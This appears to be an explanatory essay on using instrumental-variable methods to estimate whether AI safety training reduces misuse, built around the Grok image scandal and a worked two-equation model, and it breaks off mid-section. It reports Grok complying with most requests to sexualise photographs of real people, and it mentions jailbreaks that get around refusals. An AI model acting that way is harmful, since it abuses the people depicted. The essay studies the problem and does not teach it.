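# Estimating whether safety training reduces AI misuse with instrumental variables

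## Why safeguards and misuse often rise together

Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, but some users try to obtain harmful outputs anyway. Instrumental variables, a statistical method from economics for estimating cause and effect when nobody can run an experiment, could help establish how much this training reduces the harm. A researcher looks for an outside event that changed how much safety training a developer did, for reasons unrelated to how people were using the model, and then measures what happened to misuse. Economists have long used the method on similar problems, such as whether police reduce crime when cities hire more police because crime is high. No published study appears to have used it to estimate the effect of safety training on misuse.

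Safety training is training that changes a model's own behaviour so that it refuses harmful requests or answers them safely. Safeguards include safety training, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, account bans, and limits on who may use which feature. Misuse means harmful outputs that users obtain on purpose, and the misuse rate is the number of those outputs divided by some measure of use, such as the number of conversations.

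Comparing developers, or months, with more and less safety training doesn't reliably show whether the training works if developers add safeguards because misuse has risen. The comparison also fails if the rush to release a product both weakens safety work and exposes more people to the product. Both problems occurred at one company in the winter of 2025–26.

### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Anyone on X could address Grok in a public thread and get an answer there. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress people in photographs rose sharply. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I.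 Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Estimates of how many of the images were sexual vary with who counted and what they counted. The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find pictures containing women and one to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, and called this estimate conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and estimated 65%, or about 3 million, but its total included men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an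 estimated 3 million sexualized images* explained that the center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the prompts. Its total did not separate bikini pictures of invented people from photographs of real women altered without their consent.

X restricted the feature twice. On 9 January (Conger and colleagues say the 8th), it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images where they were illegal. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that Indonesia and Malaysia had by then blocked Grok altogether, and that regulators in Britain and California had announced investigations.

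The best later evidence on whether the restrictions worked comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they sampled about 2 million public Grok conversations at random times of day and kept the 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image they could still retrieve. An open-source AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. A human annotator reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. Excluding the 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the figure to 2.94%.

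The difference between the 65% from January and the 3% from March can't simply be credited to the restrictions, because the two figures measure different things. The January figure is based only on what the pictures showed, regardless of who was in them or what the user had typed. The March figure counts only cases with an explicit request, a real person and a compliant answer. Nobody has applied the March test to the January images, and the share that would have passed it could be far below 65%.

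The samples also differ, since one consists of images and the other of conversations. After 9 January only subscribers could generate images through the Grok account, and they were presumably a different group from the people who joined in over New Year. A request that Grok refused produced no image, so it was not among the 50,041, and nobody can work out from the March data how often Grok refused. Finally, the second sample began five weeks after the second restriction, by which time the craze, which Musk's own posts had encouraged, might have faded on its own. Fontana and colleagues state that they measured a rate after mitigation, with no comparable earlier period, and cannot tell whether the abuse had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

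Even a perfect before-and-after measurement would not have shown which safeguard caused any change in misuse. The paid-only rule of 9 January limited access and did not involve training. The measures of 14 January are harder to classify because X described them only as "technological measures". Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterwards largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's own app and website kept making sexual content. A filter around the X account would explain that pattern more easily than a retrained model would, but the pattern doesn't prove that X used a filter. In the March data, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so banning their accounts could have cut the misuse rate by about a fifth with no change to the model, if they had not come back under new names.

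### Reverse causation and common causes

In January, misuse of Grok rose before xAI added safeguards. The paid-only limit came 11 days after the new feature, and the second restriction came 16 days after it. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn described xAI as gradually adding safeguards under regulatory and public pressure. The company also advertised new safety jobs after the scandal. A chart of xAI's safeguards and the misuse of Grok would therefore show the two rising together, and a careless reader might conclude that safeguards cause misuse. Statisticians call this problem reverse causation. Much of the pattern in the data comes from misuse prompting safeguards, which makes it hard to estimate how safeguards affect misuse.

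The same thing can happen at companies other than xAI. David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned in 2026 and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*. According to Reuters' summary of his account, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), OpenAI relies heavily on "iterative deployment", in which it releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge. This practice is likely to produce reverse causation in the data, because misuse can prompt stronger safeguards.

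The history of the Grok episode points to a second difficulty. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes a campaign through 2025 to make Grok more popular. It draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. As part of the campaign, xAI used a new metric, "user active seconds", for the time people spent talking to Grok, and loosened its rules on sexual material. For most of the year its AI safety team had two or three people, while rivals had dozens. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. In December xAI merged the editing tools into X, which made them available to everyone with an account. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the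 same days of December.

Here the wish for more users both reduced the safety work and widened access to a feature that was easy to abuse. It was therefore a common cause, meaning something that affects both quantities under study and so makes them move together, whether or not either affects the other. A researcher who knew only that xAI had a tiny safety team and a great deal of misuse would blame all the misuse on the team's size, when some of it came from giving the tool to millions of people on the platform where the photographs already were. The account depends largely on anonymous sources, and neither company answered the Post's detailed questions, but it is unusually specific about how the wish for more users affected both safety work and access.

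### What a regression would find

Researchers usually make such comparisons by regression. Suppose someone has a spreadsheet with one row for each developer in each month. Every row records the misuse rate and the developer's safety effort, meaning the amount of safety training it applied. Plot the rows as points, with safety effort along the bottom and misuse up the side. Regression finds the straight line that runs closest to the points, by making the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible. The equation behind it is

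misuse = *a* + *b* × safety effort + *u*

The intercept *a* is the level of misuse at zero safety effort. The slope *b* is what we want to estimate, the change in misuse caused by one more unit of safety effort. The error term *u* holds everything else that affects misuse but isn't in the spreadsheet, such as a new feature, a trend among users, or a trick that spreads on a forum. The fitted line recovers the true *b* only if *u* is uncorrelated with safety effort. If they are correlated, safety effort is endogenous. Reverse causation and common causes are two sources of endogeneity.

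In a hypothetical example, each unit of a developer's safety training prevents 3 misuses per 100,000 conversations. Demand for misuse grows over four months, so that without training there would be 10, 20, 30 and then 40 misuses per 100,000 conversations. The developer responds with 1, 2, 3 and then 4 units of training, which reduces recorded misuse to 7, 14, 21 and 28. A regression of recorded misuse on training has a slope of +7, so each unit of training appears to add 7 misuses per 100,000 conversations even though it prevents 3.

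A common cause can produce the opposite error. Suppose two developers' training is equally effective, again preventing 3 misuses per unit. The first is in a hurry, so it applies 1 unit and opens its model to everybody. Without training, it would have 40 misuses per 100,000. The second applies 3 units and admits users slowly, and would have 20 without training. Recorded misuse is 37 for the first and 11 for the second. Comparing them suggests that 2 extra units of training prevent 26 misuses, or 13 per unit, which is more than four times the real effect.

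Real data would presumably contain both errors in unknown proportions, so a researcher could not trust even the sign of the slope. More observations would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Controlling for variables such as the number of users or the price of access helps account for those factors, but a researcher can rarely measure the pressure to ship a product.

### The evidence for deployment pressure

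There is no figure for this, but there is a good deal of journalism, much of it about how long OpenAI allows for safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compared this with the six months that GPT-4 had received in 2023. People quoted in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* said the motive was to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The Financial Times story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). That summary also says the company was putting less time and fewer resources into finding and mitigating risks, and the reduced mitigation is the reported detail closest to safety training.

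Similar reports continued in 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some outside testers had days before a release where they used to have weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with a usage cap with other testers. Since developers grant this access voluntarily, testers have little power to insist on more. In September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to go as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. Robinson wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied in the Reuters story that it does pause training or hold models back when it needs to slow down.

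Published testing times cast doubt on the steady decline these stories suggest. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects the times that developers and evaluators have published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 7 days with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025 but three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. METR also reported having three weeks with o3, the model that The Decoder said testers had only days to evaluate. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An AI model did most of the research for the list, miclchen only spot-checked it, and many launches have no published duration, so the list can't establish a trend of its own.

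These reports provide limited evidence about misuse, and none of them measured it. They make it credible that release dates reduce the time for safety work, which is half of what a common cause requires. But testing a model is different from training it, and a shorter evaluation leads to less safety training only if the developer would have acted on what a longer one found. The September story concerned security and monitoring during tests that involved no users. The other half of the mechanism is that the same haste raises misuse by routes other than weaker training. The Washington Post's account of xAI is the most direct evidence for this, and it covers one company. Deployment pressure is therefore a reason to distrust a plain regression, but the size of the resulting error is unknown.

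### Looking before and after

Another way to try to avoid the problem is to track one kind of system around a known date instead of comparing developers. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using 75 incidents from a public database of press reports. They compared the average level of reported incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events between about 2016 and 2023, which were fatal crashes, regulatory actions, company decisions and launches. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 17 showed a significant change. The directions of change were also inconsistent. Reported incidents fell after four of the nine events expected to increase them and rose after four of the eight expected to reduce them.

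The most instructive of the 17 is the crash of March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Over the next six months, reported incidents were 0.68 of a standard deviation lower than before. The crash itself is unlikely to have made self-driving cars safer. Uber suspended its tests within nine days, so nearly all of the "after" period was also a period of response. The study lists the suspension separately but gives it the same estimate, because the two events have the same date in monthly data, and a comparison of the same months before and after that date cannot separate their effects.

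The Grok data would have the same defect. A monthly misuse figure for January 2026 would cover the surge, the paid-only limit and the second restriction. Daily figures would be better, but companies tend to act when misuse is at its worst, and peaks often subside on their own. A safeguard introduced at the peak can therefore appear to cause a decline that would have happened anyway.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the null result. The database had no self-driving incidents in 57% of months, which leaves little chance of detecting a real change. It also records what journalists cover. When the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, press reports increased, while the collision records that California requires from operators showed Cruise's crashes dropping to almost zero. Abraham and colleagues use this case to show how far the two kinds of record can diverge,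 and a researcher who counted misuse of AI models from news stories would run the same risk.

### The idea of an instrument

The researcher needs a change in safety effort that was caused by neither misuse nor commercial haste. An instrument is a variable that shifts safety effort and is related to misuse only through that shift. Suppose a law passed years earlier requires large developers to complete extra safety training by 1 June, a date unrelated to what users are doing that spring. If the large developers add 2 units of training because of the law, and their misuse falls by 6 per 100,000 relative to small developers whom the law exempts, the researcher divides 6 by 2 and gets 3 misuses prevented per unit, which is the true effect in the earlier examples. This calculation assumes that the law affected misuse only through training. If the law also led the large developers to ban more accounts,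 the bans caused some of the fall. Real candidates for instruments tend to have flaws of this sort. The prohibition that the EU added in 2026 came after the Grok episode, so misuse may have helped to bring it about. X's blocking of images by jurisdiction restricted what users in some places could generate without necessarily changing the model's training.

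## A two-equation model of safety effort and misuse

In the example of the legal deadline, dividing the fall in misuse by the rise in safety training gave the right answer. But that example left out the possibility that a developer that sees misuse fall may put less effort into safety. A model with two equations, one for misuse and one for safety effort, can include both this response and deployment pressure. A researcher can use it to work out the size and direction of the error in a plain regression, and why the division still gives the right answer. The numbers that illustrate the model are invented.

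### The two equations

For each developer in each month,

*M* = −*bS* + *gD* + *u*

*S* = *fM* − *hD* + *pZ* + *v*

*M* is the misuse rate and *S* is safety effort. *D* is deployment pressure, the push to release sooner and more widely. *Z* is the instrument, for example the extra training that a law demands of that developer in that month. Each of them is a distance from its own average, so the equations need no intercepts. The coefficients are all positive or zero:

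- *b* is the misuse that one unit of safety effort prevents. (In the earlier regression equation *b* was the slope itself. Here the slope is −*b*.)
- *g* is the misuse that one unit of pressure adds by routes other than weaker training, such as opening a feature to everybody.
- *f* is the effort a developer adds when misuse rises by one unit.
- *h* is the effort that one unit of pressure takes away.
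- *p* is the effort that one unit of the instrument adds.

As before, *u* contains the other causes of misuse, except deployment pressure, which now has its own term. The term *v* contains the other causes of effort, such as a new head of safety who wins a bigger budget.

The model assumes that *D*, *Z*, *u* and *v* are uncorrelated with one another. This is a strong assumption for *Z*, because it means that the law's timing was unrelated to both the race between developers and any recent wave of misuse. The model also leaves *Z* out of the misuse equation. This is the exclusion restriction, which assumes that the instrument affects misuse only through safety effort. The model also gives every developer the same *b*, which is unlikely to be true of real developers.

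Misuse appears in the equation for effort, and effort appears in the equation for misuse. Economists call such a system simultaneous, though the two don't have to move at the same instant. In monthly data, for example, most of the surge in misuse of Grok and both of xAI's restrictions would fall in the same row. The editorial *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) notes that a simultaneous model can represent the point at which a back-and-forth adjustment settles.

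### Solving for effort and misuse

To see what effort depends on in the end, put the misuse equation in place of *M* in the effort equation:

*S* = *f*(−*bS* + *gD* + *u*) − *hD* + *pZ* + *v*

Move the term with *S* to the left and collect the terms in *D*:

(1 + *bf*)*S* = (*fg* − *h*)*D* + *pZ* + *fu* + *v*

Then divide:

*S* = [(*fg* − *h*)*D* + *pZ* + *fu* + *v*] / (1 + *bf*)

Putting this back into the misuse equation gives

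*M* = [(*g* + *bh*)*D* − *bpZ* + *u* − *bv*] / (1 + *bf*)

The right side of each solution now contains only outside influences. The coefficient on *Z* in the solution for effort, *p*/(1 + *bf*), is the first stage, the instrument's effect on safety effort. The coefficient on *Z* in the solution for misuse, −*bp*/(1 + *bf*), is the reduced form, the instrument's effect on misuse.

The solution for effort contains *u*, so whatever raises misuse also raises effort, through *f*. It also contains *D*, whose coefficient could have either sign. Pressure reduces effort directly (*h*), but it also increases misuse, and developers respond to the extra misuse with more effort (*fg*).

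### The slope of a plain regression

A regression of misuse on effort divides the covariance of *S* and *M*, which measures how far the two vary together, by the variance of *S*, which measures how much effort varies. Writing out *M* splits the result in two:

slope = −*b* + cov(*S*, *gD* + *u*) / var(*S*)

The regression is therefore right only if effort is unrelated to *gD* + *u*, and the solution for effort has just ruled that out, except by coincidence. Filling in the solution gives the full formula:

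slope = −*b* + (1 + *bf*) [*g*(*fg* − *h*)var(*D*) + *f* var(*u*)] / [(*fg* − *h*)²var(*D*) + *p*²var(*Z*) + var(*v*) + *f*²var(*u*)]

The factor 1 + *bf* is left over because the covariance has been divided by it once and the variance twice.

Everything after −*b* is bias. The term *f* var(*u*) comes from developers responding to misuse. It can't be negative, so it pushes the slope upwards and hides some or all of the benefit of training. The term with var(*D*) comes from deployment pressure. If *h* is larger than *fg*, pressure raises misuse and lowers effort on balance, which makes the slope too negative and exaggerates the benefit. If *h* is smaller than *fg*, developers respond to the extra misuse by adding more effort than pressure removes, so pressure also helps to hide the benefit. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how strongly developers respond to misuse, as well as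 on how much pressure weakens safety work.

Both earlier hypothetical examples are extreme cases of this formula. In the one where demand for misuse grew over four months, only *u* varied, so the slope reduces to 1/*f*. The developer added a unit of training for every 7 recorded misuses, so *f* was 1/7 and the regression slope was +7. That slope depends only on how the developer behaves, not on how well training works. In the example of the hurried developer and the careful one, only pressure varied and nobody responded to misuse, so the slope reduces to −*b* − *g*/*h*. Haste added 20 misuses and removed 2 units of training, so *g*/*h* was 10 and the regression slope was −13 instead of −3.

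In 1914 the economist Henry Moore announced a new type of demand curve, for pig iron, on which a larger quantity went with a higher price. The economist Philip Wright replied in a 1915 review that business conditions shift the demand for pig iron, and that shifting demand traces out the supply curve. Moore had probably estimated how producers respond to price and called it demand. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* quotes Wright's warning that ironmasters might trust Moore's curve and multiply their output in the hope of higher prices. A developer would make the same mistake if it cut its safety training because a regression had a positive slope.

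For less extreme cases, take *b* = 0.5, *g* = 1 and *p* = 1, and give *D*, *Z*, *u* and *v* a variance of 1 each. Suppose first that developers respond strongly to misuse and lose little effort to pressure, with *f* = 1 and *h* = 0.5. Then *fg* − *h* is 0.5 and 1 + *bf* is 1.5, and the formula gives

−0.5 + 1.5 × (0.5 + 1) / (0.25 + 1 + 1 + 1) = −0.5 + 0.69 = +0.19

Training prevents half a misuse per unit, yet the regression suggests that it causes about a fifth of one. Now suppose instead that developers barely respond and lose a lot of effort to pressure, with *f* = 0.2 and *h* = 1.5. Then *fg* − *h* is −1.3 and 1 + *bf* is 1.1:

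−0.5 + 1.1 × (−1.3 + 0.2) / (1.69 + 1 + 1 + 0.04) = −0.5 − 0.32 = −0.82

Here training looks about 65% more effective than it is. When *f* = 1 and *h* = 2, the two sources of bias cancel and the regression gives exactly −0.5, but a researcher who doesn't know *f* and *h* can't tell that they have cancelled.

### Dividing the reduced form by the first stage

The instrument's effects on effort and on misuse share the factor *p*/(1 + *bf*), and it cancels when one is divided by the other:

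[−*bp*/(1 + *bf*)] / [*p*/(1 + *bf*)] = −*b*

A researcher can estimate both effects with ordinary regressions of effort on *Z* and of misuse on *Z*, because *Z* is uncorrelated with everything else in the model. The researcher doesn't need to know *f*, *g* or *h*, or to observe deployment pressure.

| | Responsive developers (*f* = 1, *h* = 0.5) | Hurried developers (*f* = 0.2, *h* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
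| Plain regression slope | +0.19 | −0.82 |
| First stage | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Reduced form | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| Reduced form divided by first stage | −0.50 | −0.50 |

There is a quicker way to the same result, which doesn't involve the effort equation. Multiply every term of the misuse equation by *Z* and take averages over all the rows. The average of *Z* × *D* and the average of *Z* × *u* are both zero, since *Z* is uncorrelated with each of them. What remains is

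average of *ZM* = −*b* × average of *ZS*

and dividing gives −*b* again. This version shows how little the method needs. The effort equation could be wrong in many respects and the division would still work, as long as *Z* moves effort, is uncorrelated with *D* and *u*, and stays out of the misuse equation.

Philip Wright published both derivations in 1928, in Appendix B of a book about tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. He wanted to estimate the slopes of the supply and demand curves for butter and flaxseed, but he had only prices and quantities, which result from both curves at once. He therefore used "external factors" that shift one curve but not the other. A factor that shifts demand without affecting producers' costs moves the market along the supply curve and so reveals its slope. Likewise, a factor that shifts only supply reveals the slope of the demand curve. Wright didn't state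 which factors he used, but Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*, infer from the context that they were the price of a substitute for demand and the yield per acre for supply.

Some historians had credited the appendix to Wright's son Sewall, a geneticist who had invented the path diagrams used in one of the derivations. Stock and Trebbi compared its style with the known writings of both men, counting common words such as "to" and "now" and certain grammatical constructions. All six 1,000-word blocks from the appendix grouped with Philip's writing. The comparison can only show who wrote the text. Stock and Trebbi think Philip more likely had the idea, but leave open that it came out of work with Sewall. They cannot explain why other economists then ignored the appendix for almost two decades.

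### Direct and net effects

The division gives −0.5 for both groups of developers, but an outside push on training would not reduce misuse by the same amount in both. Suppose a grant pays for one more unit of training at a responsive developer, on top of whatever that developer would otherwise choose. Misuse falls by 0.5. The developer sees the fall and withdraws half a unit of effort, which leaves misuse only 0.25 below where it started. Misuse is now higher than the developer expected, so it restores some of the effort. After more rounds of adjustment, the developer settles at two-thirds of a unit of added effort and a third of a unit less misuse.

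In general, this net effect is −*b*/(1 + *bf*), which is −0.33 for the responsive developers and −0.45 for the hurried ones, who react less and so undo less of the push. The direct effect, −*b*, is the change in misuse per unit that effort actually rises, while the net effect is the change per unit of the original push. The net effect is closer to zero than the direct effect whenever developers relax as misuse falls, and if *f* is large enough, even very effective training could have almost no net effect.

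Which of the two a policymaker needs depends on the policy. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo worked out this principle in a 1943 paper on simultaneous equations. In his example, consumption and private investment help determine a country's income, and income in turn affects consumption. He then imagined a government that adjusts its spending to hold income at a chosen level. The consumption equation stays the same, but income no longer reacts to anything. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, treats this step as the origin of modern causal inference because it defines a policy's effect by changing one equation and leaving the others intact.

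Haavelmo's step, applied to safety training, is to delete the effort equation and set *S* directly. If a law fixes the amount of training exactly and regulators enforce it, the developer can't cut back when misuse falls, so each additional unit required prevents *b* misuses. If a law or grant only adds to what developers would choose for themselves, the net effect applies instead. A minimum training requirement would work like a fixed amount for developers that would otherwise do less, and would change nothing for those that already do more.

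Even the misleading slope of +0.19 has a use. An insurer that sees a responsive developer doing unusually much safety training this month, and wants to predict misuse without changing anything, should expect slightly more misuse than average, because high effort is a sign that misuse has been high. Jakob Marschak, the research director of the Cowles Commission, an economics research group at the University of Chicago, compared this kind of prediction to meteorology and the prediction of a policy's effects to engineering. In 1943 Marschak and Haavelmo exchanged letters about Haavelmo's paper, which Bjerkholt reproduces. Much of the discussion concerned when a plain regression would do and when it wouldn't. The paper's opening example is a two-equation system with neither a common cause nor an instrument, and dropping *D* and *Z* from the bias formula turns it into Haavelmo's:

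slope = [*f* var(*u*) − *b* var(*v*)] / [*f*² var(*u*) + var(*v*)]

This is a weighted average of 1/*f*, which reflects how developers respond to misuse, and −*b*, the effect of training. It moves toward 1/*f* as misuse varies more for reasons unrelated to effort, and toward −*b* as effort varies more for reasons unrelated to misuse.

### Why the instrument identifies only one equation

We can estimate *b* with the instrument, but not *f*, the strength of developers' response to misuse. Economists say that a coefficient is identified if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) illustrates how identification can fail with a fraudster who knows the true supply and demand equations, adds them together in arbitrary proportions, and passes off the mixture as the demand equation. The mixture fits every observation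 because both true equations do.

The same trick works on the effort equation of the responsive developers, which is

*S* = *M* + *Z* + (−0.5*D* + *v*)

A forger subtracts half of the misuse equation from it and rearranges the result to obtain

*S* = 2*M* + 1.33*Z* + (−1.33*D* + 1.33*v* − 0.67*u*)

Both equations hold in every row of the data. In one, developers add one unit of effort for each extra unit of misuse, and in the other they add two. The bracketed terms also differ, but nobody can observe them, so nobody could tell from any amount of data which equation is false.

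A mixture of the misuse and effort equations can't be mistaken for the misuse equation. Adding any amount of the effort equation brings in *Z*, which the model excludes from the misuse equation. *Z* can't be counted among the unobserved causes of misuse either, because the model assumes those causes are uncorrelated with *Z*. Koopmans made the same point with rainfall, which affects how much farmers supply but not how much people want to buy. Rainfall therefore identifies the demand equation, from which it is absent, but not the supply equation, in which it appears. A mixture of the two could still be mistaken for the supply equation.

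Koopmans gave two general tests. Under the order condition, an equation must leave out at least as many of the model's variables as there are other equations, which here means at least one. The misuse equation leaves out *Z* and passes. The effort equation contains *M*, *S* and *Z* and leaves out nothing, so it fails. (Counting *D* makes no difference, since it appears in both equations.) The order condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the omitted variable might have no influence in the other equation either. The rank condition rules this out. In a two-equation model it requires only that *p* isn't zero, so that the instrument affects effort. Researchers can check this by estimating the first stage. They can't check in the same way that *Z* belongs outside the misuse equation, so they have to argue for it from what they know about the law and the developers.

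The rank condition becomes more demanding in larger models. Suppose developers choose levels of both safety training and filtering, and a researcher wants to estimate the separate effect of each on misuse. There are now three equations, so the misuse equation must leave out two variables, and the researcher uses two laws. One law adds 2 units of training and 1 unit of filtering, and the other adds 4 and 2. The order condition holds, but the rank condition fails because both laws raise training and filtering in the same ratio. The researcher could estimate the combined effect of raising them in that ratio, but not how much of it was due to training. Separating the two effects would require a second law that changes training and filtering in a different ratio.

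One way to identify the effort equation is to find a variable that shifts misuse and affects effort only through misuse, such as the accidental publication of a new trick for getting around refusals. Another is to assume that the unobserved causes of effort and of misuse are unrelated. Koopmans showed that this assumption would identify the supply equation in the rainfall example, and the two Wrights had made a similar argument in a 1934 paper. But the assumption is false here, because deployment pressure is an unobserved cause of both effort and misuse.

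An identified coefficient may not mean what the researcher thinks. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* credits Koopmans, Rubin and Leipnik with formal conditions for uniqueness and treats correct interpretation as a separate matter that depends on knowledge of the subject. If a measure of safety effort counts staff who also ban accounts, the data may well determine a unique value of *b*, but that value won't be the effect of safety training.

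### Last month's effort and developer fixed effects

Two common remedies need no outside event. One is to use last month's safety effort as the instrument for this month's, since this month's misuse can't have caused last month's training. But the causes of misuse last for more than a month. A trick posted on a forum stays there and a race between developers goes on for a year, so whatever raised last month's effort is still affecting misuse now. The theorem that Koopmans cites, which allows past values to be treated as given, assumes that the disturbances in different periods are independent.

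Using last month's effort as the instrument doesn't reduce the bias if *D*, *Z*, *u* and *v* all persist to the same degree. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with its own value a month earlier, the covariances of last month's effort with this month's misuse and with this month's effort are both 0.8 times their same-month values. Dividing the first by the second cancels the 0.8 and leaves the plain regression slope, which is again +0.19 for the responsive developers. If persistence is unequal, the error changes size, but there is no reason to expect it to vanish. Even if the disturbances didn't persist, last month's training would usually still be present in the model people use this month, so it could affect misuse directly and would violate the exclusion restriction.

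The other remedy, developer fixed effects, compares each developer only with its own average over time. This removes every permanent difference between developers, including unmeasured ones such as a company's culture or the kind of customer it attracts. If deployment pressure were a permanent trait of some companies, this would help a lot. For the hurried developers, removing all the variation in *D* changes the slope from −0.82 to −0.39, which is much closer to the true −0.5.

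Fixed effects do not correct for changes within a developer over time, however, and the response to misuse consists of such changes. Subtracting xAI's average from each month's figures, for instance, would not alter the fact that xAI imposed its restrictions in response to the surge. Fixed effects can even increase the bias. Suppose that among the responsive developers *v* reflects lasting differences in how much the founders care about safety. These differences are useful to a researcher because they change effort for reasons unrelated to misuse. Fixed effects remove them, and the estimated slope goes from +0.19 to +0.50, further from the truth. Adding an effect for each month would remove shocks that hit all developers equally, such as a trick that works on every model, but not a surge at a single company like the one at xAI.

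## Measuring safety training and misuse

Estimating the effect of *S* on *M* first requires deciding what counts as each. Developers publish little about how much safety training they do, and people who misuse a model often try to hide it. Poor measurement can also invalidate an otherwise valid instrument. For example, a law that increases safety training may also make developers look harder for misuse, so that they find more of it even as it becomes less common.

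### What counts as safety training

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers five practices: filtering the data a model first learns from, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Safety training is part of post-training, when a developer adjusts the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The other four practices may also reduce misuse, but they are not the treatment.

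Data filtering is easy to confuse with safety training because both affect what the model itself can or will answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) distinguishes them by what the model still knows. Safety training blocks access to knowledge the model has, which a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around refusals) can bring out, whereas successful filtering keeps the model from learning it. Some developers also try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous material after its main training. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, groups unlearning with data filtering. A researcher who counted all post-training as safety training would therefore include some removal of knowledge.

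Filters on inputs and outputs cause a different problem, since an outsider often can't tell a filter's block from a model's refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models through the providers' official interfaces with all safety layers on, and counted a block by a classifier as non-compliance. This is a sensible way to measure what a user can get, but it combines the effects of training and filtering. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful prompts and a filter blocks 20 of the other 30, so an outside auditor sees 90 failures to comply. If the developer then retrains the model to refuse 85 and the filter blocks 10 of the other 15, the auditor sees 95, a gain of 5 points when training actually added 15. To measure the full gain, the auditor must run the same prompts with the filters off, which only the developer can arrange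 for most commercial models.

### How much safety training

A developer's safety budget is a flawed measure of its safety training because it also covers evaluations, security and the staff who ban accounts, and because the cost of the same training changes over time. Safety headcounts have the same problems.

The number of training examples devoted to refusals, or the computing power used to train on them, is closer to the definition of safety effort. But a thousand well-chosen examples may have more effect than a million repetitive ones. Developers also often train refusals and other skills in the same run, so they have to decide how much of the run to count as safety training.

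An audited refusal rate measures what the training achieved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in a test where about half the conversations were attempts to get around its safety rules. It also states that Beam answered 81.5% of harmless requests, a figure that is necessary because a model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful ones. Every attempt to answer a harmful request counted as a failure, even if the answer left out the dangerous details, so the 11.1% failure rate probably overstates how often Beam gave real help. The refusal rate also depends on the prompts, and was 94.7% for clearly harmful requests alone.

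The crudest measure is a release indicator, which records whether a model version came out after a new round of safety training. Release dates are usually public, but the indicator does not distinguish large rounds from small ones. New versions are also often more capable, which can make their harmful answers more useful.

For comparing developers, the refusal rate on fixed prompts with filters off is probably the best of these measures. However, the estimate then becomes the misuse prevented per percentage-point increase in the refusal rate. A regulator who wants to know how much misuse a dollar of safety training prevents would still need to know what it costs to raise the refusal rate by one point.

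Random errors in measured safety training pull the slope of a plain regression toward zero, but they average out of the first stage of instrumental variables because they are unrelated to the instrument. Errors that the instrument causes do bias the estimate. If a law adds 2 units of real training and also leads a developer to relabel 2 units of existing work as safety training, the measured first stage is 4 instead of 2, so the estimated effect is half the true one.

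### Requests and fulfilment

The misuse rate is the product of two rates:

misuse per conversation = harmful requests per conversation × share of harmful requests fulfilled

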